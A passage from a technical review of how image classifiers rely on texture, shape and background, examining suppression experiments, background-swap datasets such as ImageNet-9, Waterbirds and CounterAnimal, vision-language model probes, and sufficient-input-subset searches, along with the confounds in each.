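For example, a two-class model that falls from 90% to 70% scores 0.5, because it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

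On ordinary photographs, disrupting local shape again reduced performance the most. In medical imaging, removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the datasets, which included tissue samples, blood cells and skin lesions. It made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening texture reduced performance on tissue and blood cells but had relatively little effect on retinas and skin.

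Weakening texture in aerial images substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, have no distinctive outline and differ mainly in their surface pattern. A model that relies on texture here is probably using the intended cue, and training it to prefer shape could make it worse.

Reliance on colour is harder to judge in medical images. Colour has diagnostic value in dermatology and in the study of tissue, but it can also come from one laboratory's stain or camera. Greyscale conversion removes both, so the test does not show whether the model used a medically useful cue or a shortcut. An experimenter would have to test the model on images from other laboratories to find out.

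Starting from a network trained on ImageNet made Burgert and colleagues' aerial models up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour and, in some cases, up to 7% more sensitive to the loss of shape.

### How much each alteration removes

A fair comparison of shape and texture requires alterations of similar strength. Burgert and colleagues' own validation measurements suggest that their alterations differed in strength. The bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, by two measures (0.55 and 0.49 of the original). After the 6 × 6 shuffle, two measures of agreement with the original edges fell to 0.21 and 0.15. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue but does not eliminate it, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* objects that their test does not fully account for low-level texture.

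People lost about 2% of their accuracy with the filter and about 24% with the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the shuffled images were much harder for people as well as for networks. The 3 × 3 shuffle is closer to the filter in difficulty, since people lost 3.5% with it. The standard ResNet-50 had similar losses with the 3 × 3 shuffle (17%, without global shape) and the filter (20%, without texture). The match in difficulty is only rough, however, because people made so few errors on either kind of image.

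Besides rearranging parts, the shuffle creates straight seams between tiles and puts pieces of background next to pieces of the object. To isolate the effect of the seams, Burgert and colleagues copied them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle, so they could account for nearly half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, scored 0.91 with the seams alone and 0.35 with the full shuffle. Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that seams cannot explain the whole effect, but the share that seams could explain differs greatly between networks.

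Even a network with no access to global shape could do badly on these images. Only about 2% of the 33-pixel windows in a photograph lie entirely inside one of the 37-pixel tiles. The rest cross a seam, so the shuffle would alter nearly every patch that a 33-pixel BagNet uses. About 65% of 9-pixel windows would remain whole. A large drop in accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle is therefore consistent with reliance on either local shape or coarse texture, such as the blotches on a giraffe.

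Familiarity with pasted rectangles may also matter. The training method CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, eight of their twelve networks used CutMix. These eight kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, while the other four kept between 22% and 42%. The training recipes differ in many other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that CutMix caused the difference. But Burgert and colleagues warn that such similarities between training and testing could affect their results, and the modern ResNet-50's gain from 28% to 62% may partly reflect training on images with similar seams.

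The choice of photographs also favoured the networks, because Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. Across all 1000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy after the bilateral filter, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. Part of this difference may arise because telling 1000 classes apart requires finer detail than telling 16 apart.

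The ranking of the cues did not change, however. The average under the 6 × 6 shuffle was 24%, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebra, stone wall and spider's web were among the classes that relied unusually little on local shape. The ranking was also the same when the network's top prediction counted regardless of its probability. With that scoring, the standard ResNet-50 got 36% under the 6 × 6 shuffle and 84% under the filter.

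### Comparing alterations at equal damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues argue that accuracy may drop either because the network depends heavily on the suppressed cue or because the alteration destroyed much of the information that distinguishes the categories. They therefore estimate the destroyed information separately, using their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI).

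To calculate it, they describe each image with wavelets, which record how much detail of various sizes and orientations each region contains. They reduce this description to at most 512 numbers, then use linear discriminant analysis to find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories. They fit all these steps to the unaltered images and apply them unchanged to the altered ones.

Let zᵢ be the position of image i in the resulting space, μₖ the average position of category k, nₖ its number of images, and μ the average of all the images. The separation between categories is

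J = Σₖ nₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ∈ₖ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖².

The numerator grows as the categories move apart, and the denominator grows as the images within each category spread out. With J_clean for the unaltered images and J_cond for the altered ones,

SDI = 1 − J_cond / J_clean.

For instance, if an alteration lowers J from 4 to 3, its SDI is 0.25. An SDI of zero means the categories are as well separated as before.

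Jiang and colleagues selected 800 photographs by the same method as Burgert and colleagues and altered them in two ways, each at many strengths. They used Gaussian blur to weaken the texture and grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, to disrupt the shape. They then compared the accuracy of five ImageNet-trained CNNs at similar values of SDI. All five lost more of their accuracy under blur than under distortion, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found with their filter and 6 × 6 shuffle.

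Matching the damage explains only part of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. At one pair of settings that they did not match by SDI, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. For the other four, changing the alterations was enough to reverse the ranking at these settings.

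Gaussian blur weakens fine contours as well as surface detail. One measure of agreement with the original edges fell to 0.57 after blurring at this setting, compared with 0.86 after bilateral filtering. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of local shape.

Grid distortion, by contrast, leaves contours continuous and most surfaces recognisable. It lowered the edge measures to 0.22 and 0.015, but Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a photograph by five pixels also lowers them sharply, without changing how anyone would label the object. The low values therefore do not establish that the distortion removed much useful shape.

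### What the SDI can match

The SDI depends on handcrafted features that neither people nor the tested networks use. If these features respond weakly to blur, matching by SDI will pair a severe blur with a mild distortion. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of the separation between categories, but these comparisons do not test whether wavelets are a suitable description.

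The space is also fitted to the same 800 images that define J_clean. With 512 dimensions and so few images, the method can separate categories partly by chance. Even if the 512 numbers were pure Gaussian noise, J would still be about 512 / (800 − 16 − 512 − 1), or 1.9. Some of J_clean may therefore be an accidental fit to these photographs, and the SDI counts any loss of that fit as a loss of category information. Blur and distortion may reduce this accidental fit at different rates. Fitting the space on one set of photographs and calculating the SDI on another would limit the problem.

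Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, images and features they tested. They are right that, without a common scale, a larger drop in accuracy does not imply greater reliance. Their results weaken the claim that CNNs rely more on shape than on texture, but do not establish that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

They also found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs. At the unmatched settings, five transformers retained an average of 84% under both alterations, while the CNNs retained 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. The transformers' internal features also remained better at predicting brain activity, which other researchers had recorded while eight people viewed photographs. But those photographs were the unaltered originals, so this test measures how stable a network's features are, not how people perceive blurred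 or distorted objects.

### Rearranging parts without cutting them

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests global shape with sets of 16 tiles, drawn by an image generator, that form one object in one order and a different object in another. The same tiles might make a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both objects, which happens by chance just over 1% of the time.

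BagNets scored close to chance, as expected. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. Training on repainted photographs or adversarial attacks considerably raised networks' shape bias but made little difference to this score. Evidently, a network can learn to prefer shape in conflict images without becoming much better at using the arrangement of parts.

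Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, reached a similar conclusion with an odd-one-out test. Each trial combined an ImageNet photograph with two synthetic versions that had the same local patterns in a random layout. The network's choice was the image whose final features differed most from those of the other two. People picked the photograph 85.5% of the time, a standard ResNet-50 69.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs 52.6%. Guessing would give 33.3%. The test measures whether a network's features change with layout, but its classifications may not depend on layout even if its features do.

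The ViT in the table kept 93% of its accuracy under the 3 × 3 shuffle, which disrupts global shape, so it did not need global shape for most photographs. A low score on the anagrams, by contrast, shows that a network cannot make much use of global shape when the parts alone are uninformative. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy under the shuffle and also did well in both of the tests that require global shape. High accuracy after a cue is removed may therefore mean that the cue was never useful to the classifier, or that the classifier had other cues to rely on.

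### Preference and reliance compared

The table collects results for ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training. The experiments differ in their exact scoring, so small differences mean little.

| Alteration | Cue mainly affected | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | Texture | 80 |
| Gaussian blur | Texture and fine contours | 64 |
| 3 × 3 shuffle | Global shape | 83 |
| Grid distortion | Shape, with contours still continuous | 72 |
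| 6 × 6 shuffle | Local shape and coarse texture | 28 |

Weakening texture leaves between 64% and 80% of the network's accuracy, and disrupting shape leaves between 28% and 83%. Because the ranges overlap, an experimenter can make either texture or shape appear more important by choosing which alterations to use.

Other findings depend less on that choice. In both studies, greyscale conversion reduced every network's accuracy less than weakening texture did, at least on everyday photographs. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did under all four of Burgert and colleagues' alterations. It lost accuracy under the filter and the blur, although neither removes texture completely, but kept well over half of its accuracy under each. So it uses fine surface detail in ordinary photographs, but can often classify them correctly with less of it.

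That is compatible with its shape bias of 22% on conflict images. The two-cue model with weights of 3 and 4 also worked without texture but followed texture when the two cues conflicted. The title *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* uses "biased" to mean reliance on texture, while the 2018 paper it contradicts measured preference for texture.

Burgert and colleagues separately object to the measured preference for texture because style transfer repaints the background along with the object, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. The 2018 control that confined the texture to an object's silhouette supports this objection, since the preference for texture was weaker there. The preference did not disappear, and suppression experiments could not show that it had, because their altered photographs contain no evidence for a competing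 class.

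## Changing the background behind an object

Background is easier to isolate than texture because the object and its background occupy different pixels. An experimenter can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto a conflicting scene or a plain black background.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made both kinds of picture from the same photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class. They used a program called GrabCut to trace the outline of each object, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

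The table lists the eight versions of the test set and a ResNet-50's accuracy on each. The model was trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | Random, from the same class | 89.9 |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1 |
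| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | Random, from a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | Random, from the next class on the list | 71.2 |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8 |
| Only-BG-T | Box covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6 |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0 |

Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background by the gap between two of these versions:

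background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand = 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs gives a larger drop in accuracy, 20.7 points. But accuracy drops 6.4 points even when the new background comes from the right class, perhaps because of rough edges around the cut-out. Both Mixed versions contain the same pasting artefacts, so the gap between them isolates the effect of the background's class.

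The network also did worse on random scenes than on black ones, which suggests that a wrong background does more harm than a missing one. With the object hidden behind strips of background, it still classified 43.6% of the pictures correctly. Xiao and colleagues didn't use a generative program to fill the hidden box because it might have learned to paint an insect onto a flower. The size of the box could account for some of the correct answers, since a fish and a vehicle tend to fill different amounts of the frame. To estimate this effect, they took a network trained only on objects against black and tested it on the background-only pictures. It scored about 23%, so box size could explain part of the 43.6% but probably not all of it.

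They also report that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set needs the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that it classifies the whole photograph correctly but fails when the object is moved to a random scene. That is probably an overestimate, because moving the object lowered accuracy even when the new scene was of the right class. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on scenes of the right class and 53.6% on random scenes.

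In the most extreme test, the researchers searched for the background most likely to mislead the network about each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. The most effective insect background made it classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These figures show what an adversary could do with a large choice of backgrounds. The 28.8% error rate on Mixed-Next is a better guide to what happens when the background is wrong but wasn't chosen to cause errors.

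### What a swap shows that a heat map does not

Training on Mixed-Rand pictures removed the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones, while one trained on the original photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6%. The Mixed-Rand model was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 73.2% against 86.0%.

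Xiao and colleagues also drew saliency heat maps of both networks for two photographs, and the retrained network's maps highlighted more of the object. This is consistent with the measured gap but could not have established it. A heat map of one picture doesn't show what the network would output if the same object had a different background, or how many correct answers depend on the background. Swapping the background while keeping the object fixed measures the effect on accuracy directly. But a swap replaces the whole background at once, so it can't locate the cue, which might be a few pixels at the image's border.

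### From a matching scene to a distant one

Same-class and random-class backgrounds give only two levels of mismatch. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, put mismatch on a scale. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 scenes from which they had erased the original object, making 953,862 pictures. To measure how far an object's class i is from the scene's original class j, they used the final layer of trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights u for each class:

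D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖).

The distance is small when a classifier uses similar features to recognise both classes. Bersch and colleagues standardised this distance and averaged it over ten networks, then tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and a CLIP model. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest scenes, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

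Pasting could produce such a decline if, for example, the objects in distant scenes were smaller. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pictures, including the object's size, position and outline, and found that none varied much with distance. Adjusting for position, size and the average difficulty of each scene and cut-out reduced the decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. On a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, adjusting for jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference. They concede that they can't fully separate a mismatch in meaning between a particular object and scene from a visual mismatch, such as sunlight from the wrong side.

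The steady decline also depends on how distance is defined. When distance was measured by steps in WordNet, a dictionary-like tree of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again. For 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy tended to rise with distance, contrary to the average. These scenes were more often human environments than natural ones.

One vision transformer misclassified some images even though many of their patches still indicated the correct object. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions. As with shape in the decoding experiments, the model contained the relevant information, but that information did not determine its top prediction.

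### Waterbirds and the worst group

An experimenter can build a correlation into the training data instead of testing for one that a network may have learned. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a dataset they used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the dataset as 4,795 bird pictures from one collection combined with land or water scenes from another. Most birds appear in their usual habitat, so waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the two minority groups.

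A network that classifies by the scene alone would be right for every bird in its usual habitat and wrong for every other bird. If the minority groups made up 5% of the test pictures, its average accuracy would still be 95%. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of whichever of the four groups does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g).

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training reached 98.1% average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but 70.7% accuracy on the worst group.

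The background also affects models trained on much broader data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water backgrounds but only 70.1% on land backgrounds. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Worst-group accuracy covers only predefined groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most training methods dropped notably. A method can do well on "waterbirds on land" overall and still fail on some species in that group.

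### Animals photographed in unusual places

The effect of background can also be tested with natural photographs, without pasting. In the wildlife-camera experiment, where error more than doubled at new sites, Beery and colleagues used training pictures and familiar-site test pictures from different days. The mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The classifier needed about 500 training examples of a species to reach 18% error at familiar sites and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. Adding more pictures from the same cameras helped little. On pictures cropped to the animal, using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%. Error at new sites rose by about 30% for finding the animal in the frame, compared with 115% for naming it.

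In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared photographs of the same species in different surroundings. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the photographs. If the model's accuracy for an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

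Its average drop of 30.2 points is not very informative, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups using that model's own failures. The other CLIP models are a fairer test, and their drops ranged from 9.4 to 24.2 points. Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are not always more robust. But a dataset built from CLIP's failures would tend to favour other models even if both kinds depended equally on background. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading images and found that CLIP was more robust to them than linear classifiers were.

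Two later papers question whether the background explains the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the same models with everything but the object masked out. For two large CLIP models the drop hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. A bear on grass may well be farther away than a bear on snow, or in a different pose. Natural photographs have no cut edges, but the experimenter can't control what else changes with the background.

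### Models that answer questions about images

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for misleading surroundings. For each target object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a feeder near a bird. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The model under test has to answer whether the target object is in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. A cue can be scenery or another object, but it always lies outside the target object.

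The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The first two columns of figures are for photographs that contain the object, and the last two are for photographs that don't.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
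| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models missed objects more often when the cue was missing and reported absent objects more often when it was present. These gaps are for the most influential cue found for each object, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. Selecting the largest of many noisy measurements also inflates the gaps, although Hosseini and colleagues found that they exceeded a random baseline. The photographs are natural, so an object without its usual surroundings may also be harder to detect because it is smaller or partly hidden.

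Instructions did not solve the problem. When the prompt named the most influential cue, Qwen2-VL's gap in recognising objects on a set of difficult ImageNet photographs rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Simple classifiers fitted to the output of a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model, showed a gap of about 6 points, so some of the dependence arises before the language model processes the image.

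### Whether better models depend less on background

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their gaps to compare models. The order of the two Qwen models, for example, depends on the dataset. The newer model, from 2026, has a smaller recognition gap than its predecessor on COCO (10.5 against 15.2 points) but a larger gap on ImageNet photographs (13.8 against 6.7). All five models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

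Better or larger models lose fewer points of accuracy when the background changes, and Xiao et al. and Wang et al. both conclude that these models are more robust. However, their errors do not increase by a smaller factor than those of weaker models. The table shows both measures for a weaker and a stronger model from each paper. The ImageNet-9 models are the least and most accurate of the five ImageNet-pretrained models that Xiao et al. used. The CounterAnimal models are a medium-sized and a very large CLIP model trained on the same data.

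| Test and model | Error, favourable background (%) | Error, changed background (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, weaker | 30.3 | 43.9 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-9, stronger | 14.6 | 22.4 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| CounterAnimal, smaller | 26.8 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CounterAnimal, larger | 12.4 | 23.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The stronger models make fewer errors on every kind of background, which matters to most users. But changing the background still multiplies their errors by about the same factor as it does for weaker models, so they still use the background. When the object was hidden, the stronger ImageNet-9 model was right more often than the weaker one (20.6% against 15.7%), so it is also better at extracting evidence from the scene.

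The amount of training data seems to matter less than its selection. For a medium-sized CLIP model, moving from 400 million to 2 billion image–caption pairs reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, probably because larger datasets contain the same associations between animals and places. With two datasets that were filtered more carefully, the drops were 16.1 and 14.4 points.

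### When context is evidence

People use context too, and for good reason. A brown shape in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape on a beach. If an animal looks the same wherever it stands, the correct way to combine the evidence is

odds of cow against dog = (odds from the animal's appearance) × (odds from the scene).

Suppose dogs are ten times as common as cows on beaches. If the animal's appearance favours "cow" by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for a cow. If the picture is blurred and the appearance favours "cow" by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are about 3 to 1 for a dog, so "dog" is a sound guess even if the animal turns out to be a cow.

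A background gap above zero doesn't prove that a network reasons badly. Mixed-Rand makes the scene uninformative, so even an ideal observer of ordinary photographs would lose some accuracy when the object was unclear. Xiao and colleagues accept that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted, but they argue that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because most ImageNet objects are easy for people to recognise. That is plausible, but they did not test people on the pasted pictures.

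Relying on the background is an error when the scene outweighs clear evidence from the object. A feeder makes a bird more likely, but an unobstructed view of an empty feeder should be enough to rule one out. The false "yes" answers in the SpurLens tests are therefore hard to defend as sound inference, at least when the photograph is clear.

Relying on the background is also an error when people use the model in places where the background no longer predicts the object in the same way. Each of Beery and colleagues' cameras recorded its own mix of species, so a classifier that recognises the site can make a good guess about the animal. At a new site, the same rule is a shortcut because the mix of species may differ. Even at a familiar site, the classifier would tend to miss a species that had just arrived, and Beery and colleagues point out that rare and novel events are often the most important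 to detect.

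## Finding the smallest part of an image that a classifier needs

To find out which pixels are enough for a classifier's decision, an experimenter can mask a photograph piece by piece until only a sufficient input subset (SIS) remains. This can locate a cue within the background, which background swaps can't do. If the remaining pixels of a cow photograph all show grass, the classifier can output "cow" from the background alone, though it may still have used the animal when it classified the whole photograph.

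### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, gave the SIS a formal definition. Let f_c(x) be the probability that a classifier assigns to class c for an image x, and let x_S be the same image with every pixel outside the set S masked. An SIS is a minimal set S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses, such as 0.9. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of S reaches the threshold alone.

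Most networks have no way to represent a missing pixel, so Carter and colleagues replaced each masked pixel with its average value over the dataset. They chose the average over zero because zeros changed the predictions more. If the classifier's confidence reaches the threshold τ even when the whole image is masked, the method returns no subset, since no particular pixel accounts for the decision.

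An image can contain several such subsets, so Carter and colleagues collect subsets that share no pixels until the classifier's confidence on the remaining pixels falls below τ.

### Removing pixels one at a time

Checking every subset of pixels is infeasible, because even 100 pixels have about 10³⁰ subsets, so the method searches in two stages. The first stage, BackSelect, temporarily masks each visible pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, and records the order. The second stage, FindSIS, starts from the fully masked image and restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

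For example, take an image with five pixels: one of a cow's hide, one of its horn, two of grass and one of sky. Each term below is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked:

P(cow) = σ(−3 + 4·hide + 3·horn + 3·grass₁ + 3·grass₂ − 0.5·sky).

The horn and the two grass pixels have equal weights, so the program has to break ties. Suppose it masks the horn first, then grass₁.

| Pixel masked | Pixels still visible | P(cow) |
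|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 0.9999 |
| Sky | Hide, horn, grass₁, grass₂ | 1.0000 |
| Horn | Hide, grass₁, grass₂ | 0.9991 |
| Grass₁ | Hide, grass₂ | 0.982 |
| Grass₂ | Hide | 0.731 |
| Hide | None | 0.047 |

With τ = 0.9, the second stage restores the hide, which gives 0.731, and then grass₂, which gives 0.982, so the first SIS is the hide and grass₂. The program then masks those two pixels to look for another SIS. The other three pixels still give 0.924, so it searches again and finds the horn and grass₁, which together give 0.953. The sky alone gives only 0.029, so the search ends.

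The first SIS is sufficient but not necessary, because the classifier still outputs "cow" at 0.924 without it. The result also depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program had masked both grass pixels before the horn, the first SIS would have been the hide and the horn, and the second would have been the two grass pixels. That result would suggest that grass is enough, while the original run suggests that the classifier always needs part of the animal, even though the classifier and the image are the same in both.

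In the first stage, the program keeps masking pixels after the confidence drops below τ, because in a real network the confidence can recover as more pixels are masked. The method guarantees that masking any one pixel of an SIS takes the confidence below τ, but not that the image contains no smaller SIS.

### A faster search for large photographs

A 299 by 299 photograph has 89,401 pixels, so a single search of this kind would run the network about 4 billion times. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster version called Batched Gradient SIS. It calculates the derivative of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates the effect of masking each pixel in a single calculation. It then masks the 100 pixels whose removal should reduce the confidence least, and repeats both steps. Afterwards it restores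 the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. This takes about 900 gradient calculations per photograph.

The resulting subset is always sufficient, because the program checks it with the network, but it can be larger than necessary. With batches of two, the five-pixel search would first mask the sky and the horn, then both grass pixels, and finally the hide. It would then restore the hide, followed by the grass batch, and return three pixels, although the hide and either grass pixel would be enough.

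Derivatives only approximate the effect of masking a pixel, because masking replaces the pixel completely instead of changing it slightly. The faster search may therefore remove pixels in a different order from the original search.

### Confident labels from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the faster search to Inception v3, a CNN with 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The network needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. The average varied by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

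Many of these pixels lay outside the labelled object. They were mostly on the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light. Across 1000 photographs, the pixels were concentrated along the image borders. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, defined as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. They also found examples in a vision transformer and in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks.

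Carter and colleagues used the original search on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. At a threshold of 0.99, a ResNet18 needed on average 2.5% of the pixels, about 26 of 1,024. When they kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the search and blanked out the rest, the ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the test images correctly. Networks of this design averaged 95.2% on full images and 10.1% on a random 5% of pixels, no better than guessing.

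Four people classified 100 such images and got 19% right. They got 40% right with 30% of the pixels visible, and 68% right with half visible. This shows that the network can classify images that mean little to people, but the comparison favors the networks because the search chose pixels that suited them.

The selected pixels worked mainly for the network used to select them. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first network's 5% subsets correctly. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that the training images contain many different patterns that a network could learn to use. The search may also have exploited quirks in how the first network responds to heavily masked images, which would not transfer to other networks.

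### From border pixels to reliance on background

Carter and colleagues conclude from the border pixels that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But a photograph usually contains more than one sufficient set, so finding one in the background doesn't rule out another on the object. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for small groups of image patches that were enough for a confident classification. It found about two per image when the groups could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch.

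Removing a set of pixels that is sufficient for a classification may also leave that classification unchanged. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs that a network could classify from one small patch, and just as confidently without that patch. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) accordingly treats sufficient and necessary pixels as separate sets. To show that a classifier needs the border, an experimenter would have to mask the border and leave the rest of the photograph visible.

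The location of the pixels also depends on the search. When Carter and colleagues ran the faster search on CIFAR-10, it selected pixels near the image edges much more than the original search had for the ResNet18. They removed one pixel at a time in this test, so the difference came from using derivatives rather than from removing pixels in batches. They used only the faster search on ImageNet because the original would take too long, so some of the border pattern found there may be a product of the search.

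Another border pattern did turn out to be an artefact. In the original search, the pixels selected for the ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues suspected the program's tie-breaking. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties differently, the pixels moved towards the centre.

They reply that every subset is sufficient regardless of which search found it, and that both searches find subsets people can't interpret. This defends their claim about overinterpretation well, but it doesn't support a claim about background, which depends on where the pixels are.

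Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used a different search on 15 networks. Their program, ReX, divides an image into four parts, tests combinations of them with the rest masked, and subdivides the parts that preserve the label. After repeating this from several random starting divisions, it ranks the pixels by estimated influence and restores them in that order until the network's original top label returns. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which these pixels nearly always lay inside the labelled object or overlapped it. Overlap is a weak requirement, since a set that lies mostly in the background can meet it, but this result still differs from finding pixels concentrated at the borders.

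ReX's sufficient sets were also larger, averaging 23.9% of the image for Inception V3 compared with 9.1% in the earlier study, even though ReX only had to recover the top label and not 90% confidence. The two studies used different photographs and separately obtained versions of the network, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But any sufficient set only puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and the gap suggests that ReX's limit is loose.

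Different networks also had different sets. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient,

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. For the most accurate network of each type, the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Part of this is due to size. EVA Giant, a large vision transformer, needed about 5% of the image and Inception V4 about 22%, so their score could hardly exceed 0.38 even if the smaller set lay entirely within the larger. Their actual score was 0.14.

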